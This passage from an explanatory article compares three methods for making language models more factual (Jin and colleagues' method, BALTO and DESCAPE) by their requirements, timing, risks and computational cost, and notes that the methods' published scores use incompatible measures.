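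DESCAPE took only 10 per cent longer per token than greedy decoding. It could penalise a correct name that depends heavily on stored knowledge, but this seems to be rare in short answers. When the correct token was already the model's first choice, DESCAPE kept it there at least 97.9 per cent of the time.

### How the three methods compare

| Method | What it needs | When it acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
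| Jin and colleagues | a classifier and a pretrained model with better recall | after the chat model drafts a critical token | the sentence may have no true ending |
| BALTO | reference documents and a reliable judge | during training | fewer facts, or errors copied from documents |
| DESCAPE | access to the model's layers and a probe for each model | before the program chooses a token | penalising true facts, with little gain on some models |

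BALTO is the most practical of the three for a system that answers from trusted documents, because it adds no work after training. Without documents, DESCAPE takes much less computation to run than Jin and colleagues' method, but its gains are less consistent. Neither method can supply a fact that none of its models has learned.

The published scores don't show which method improves accuracy most. Jin and colleagues mainly count correct answers, while BALTO's main measure is the share of answers without unsupported claims, which a model can raise by saying less. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar problem in five papers on training models to be factual. The five papers had no model or test set in common, and one gave credit for refusals while another left them out of the score.
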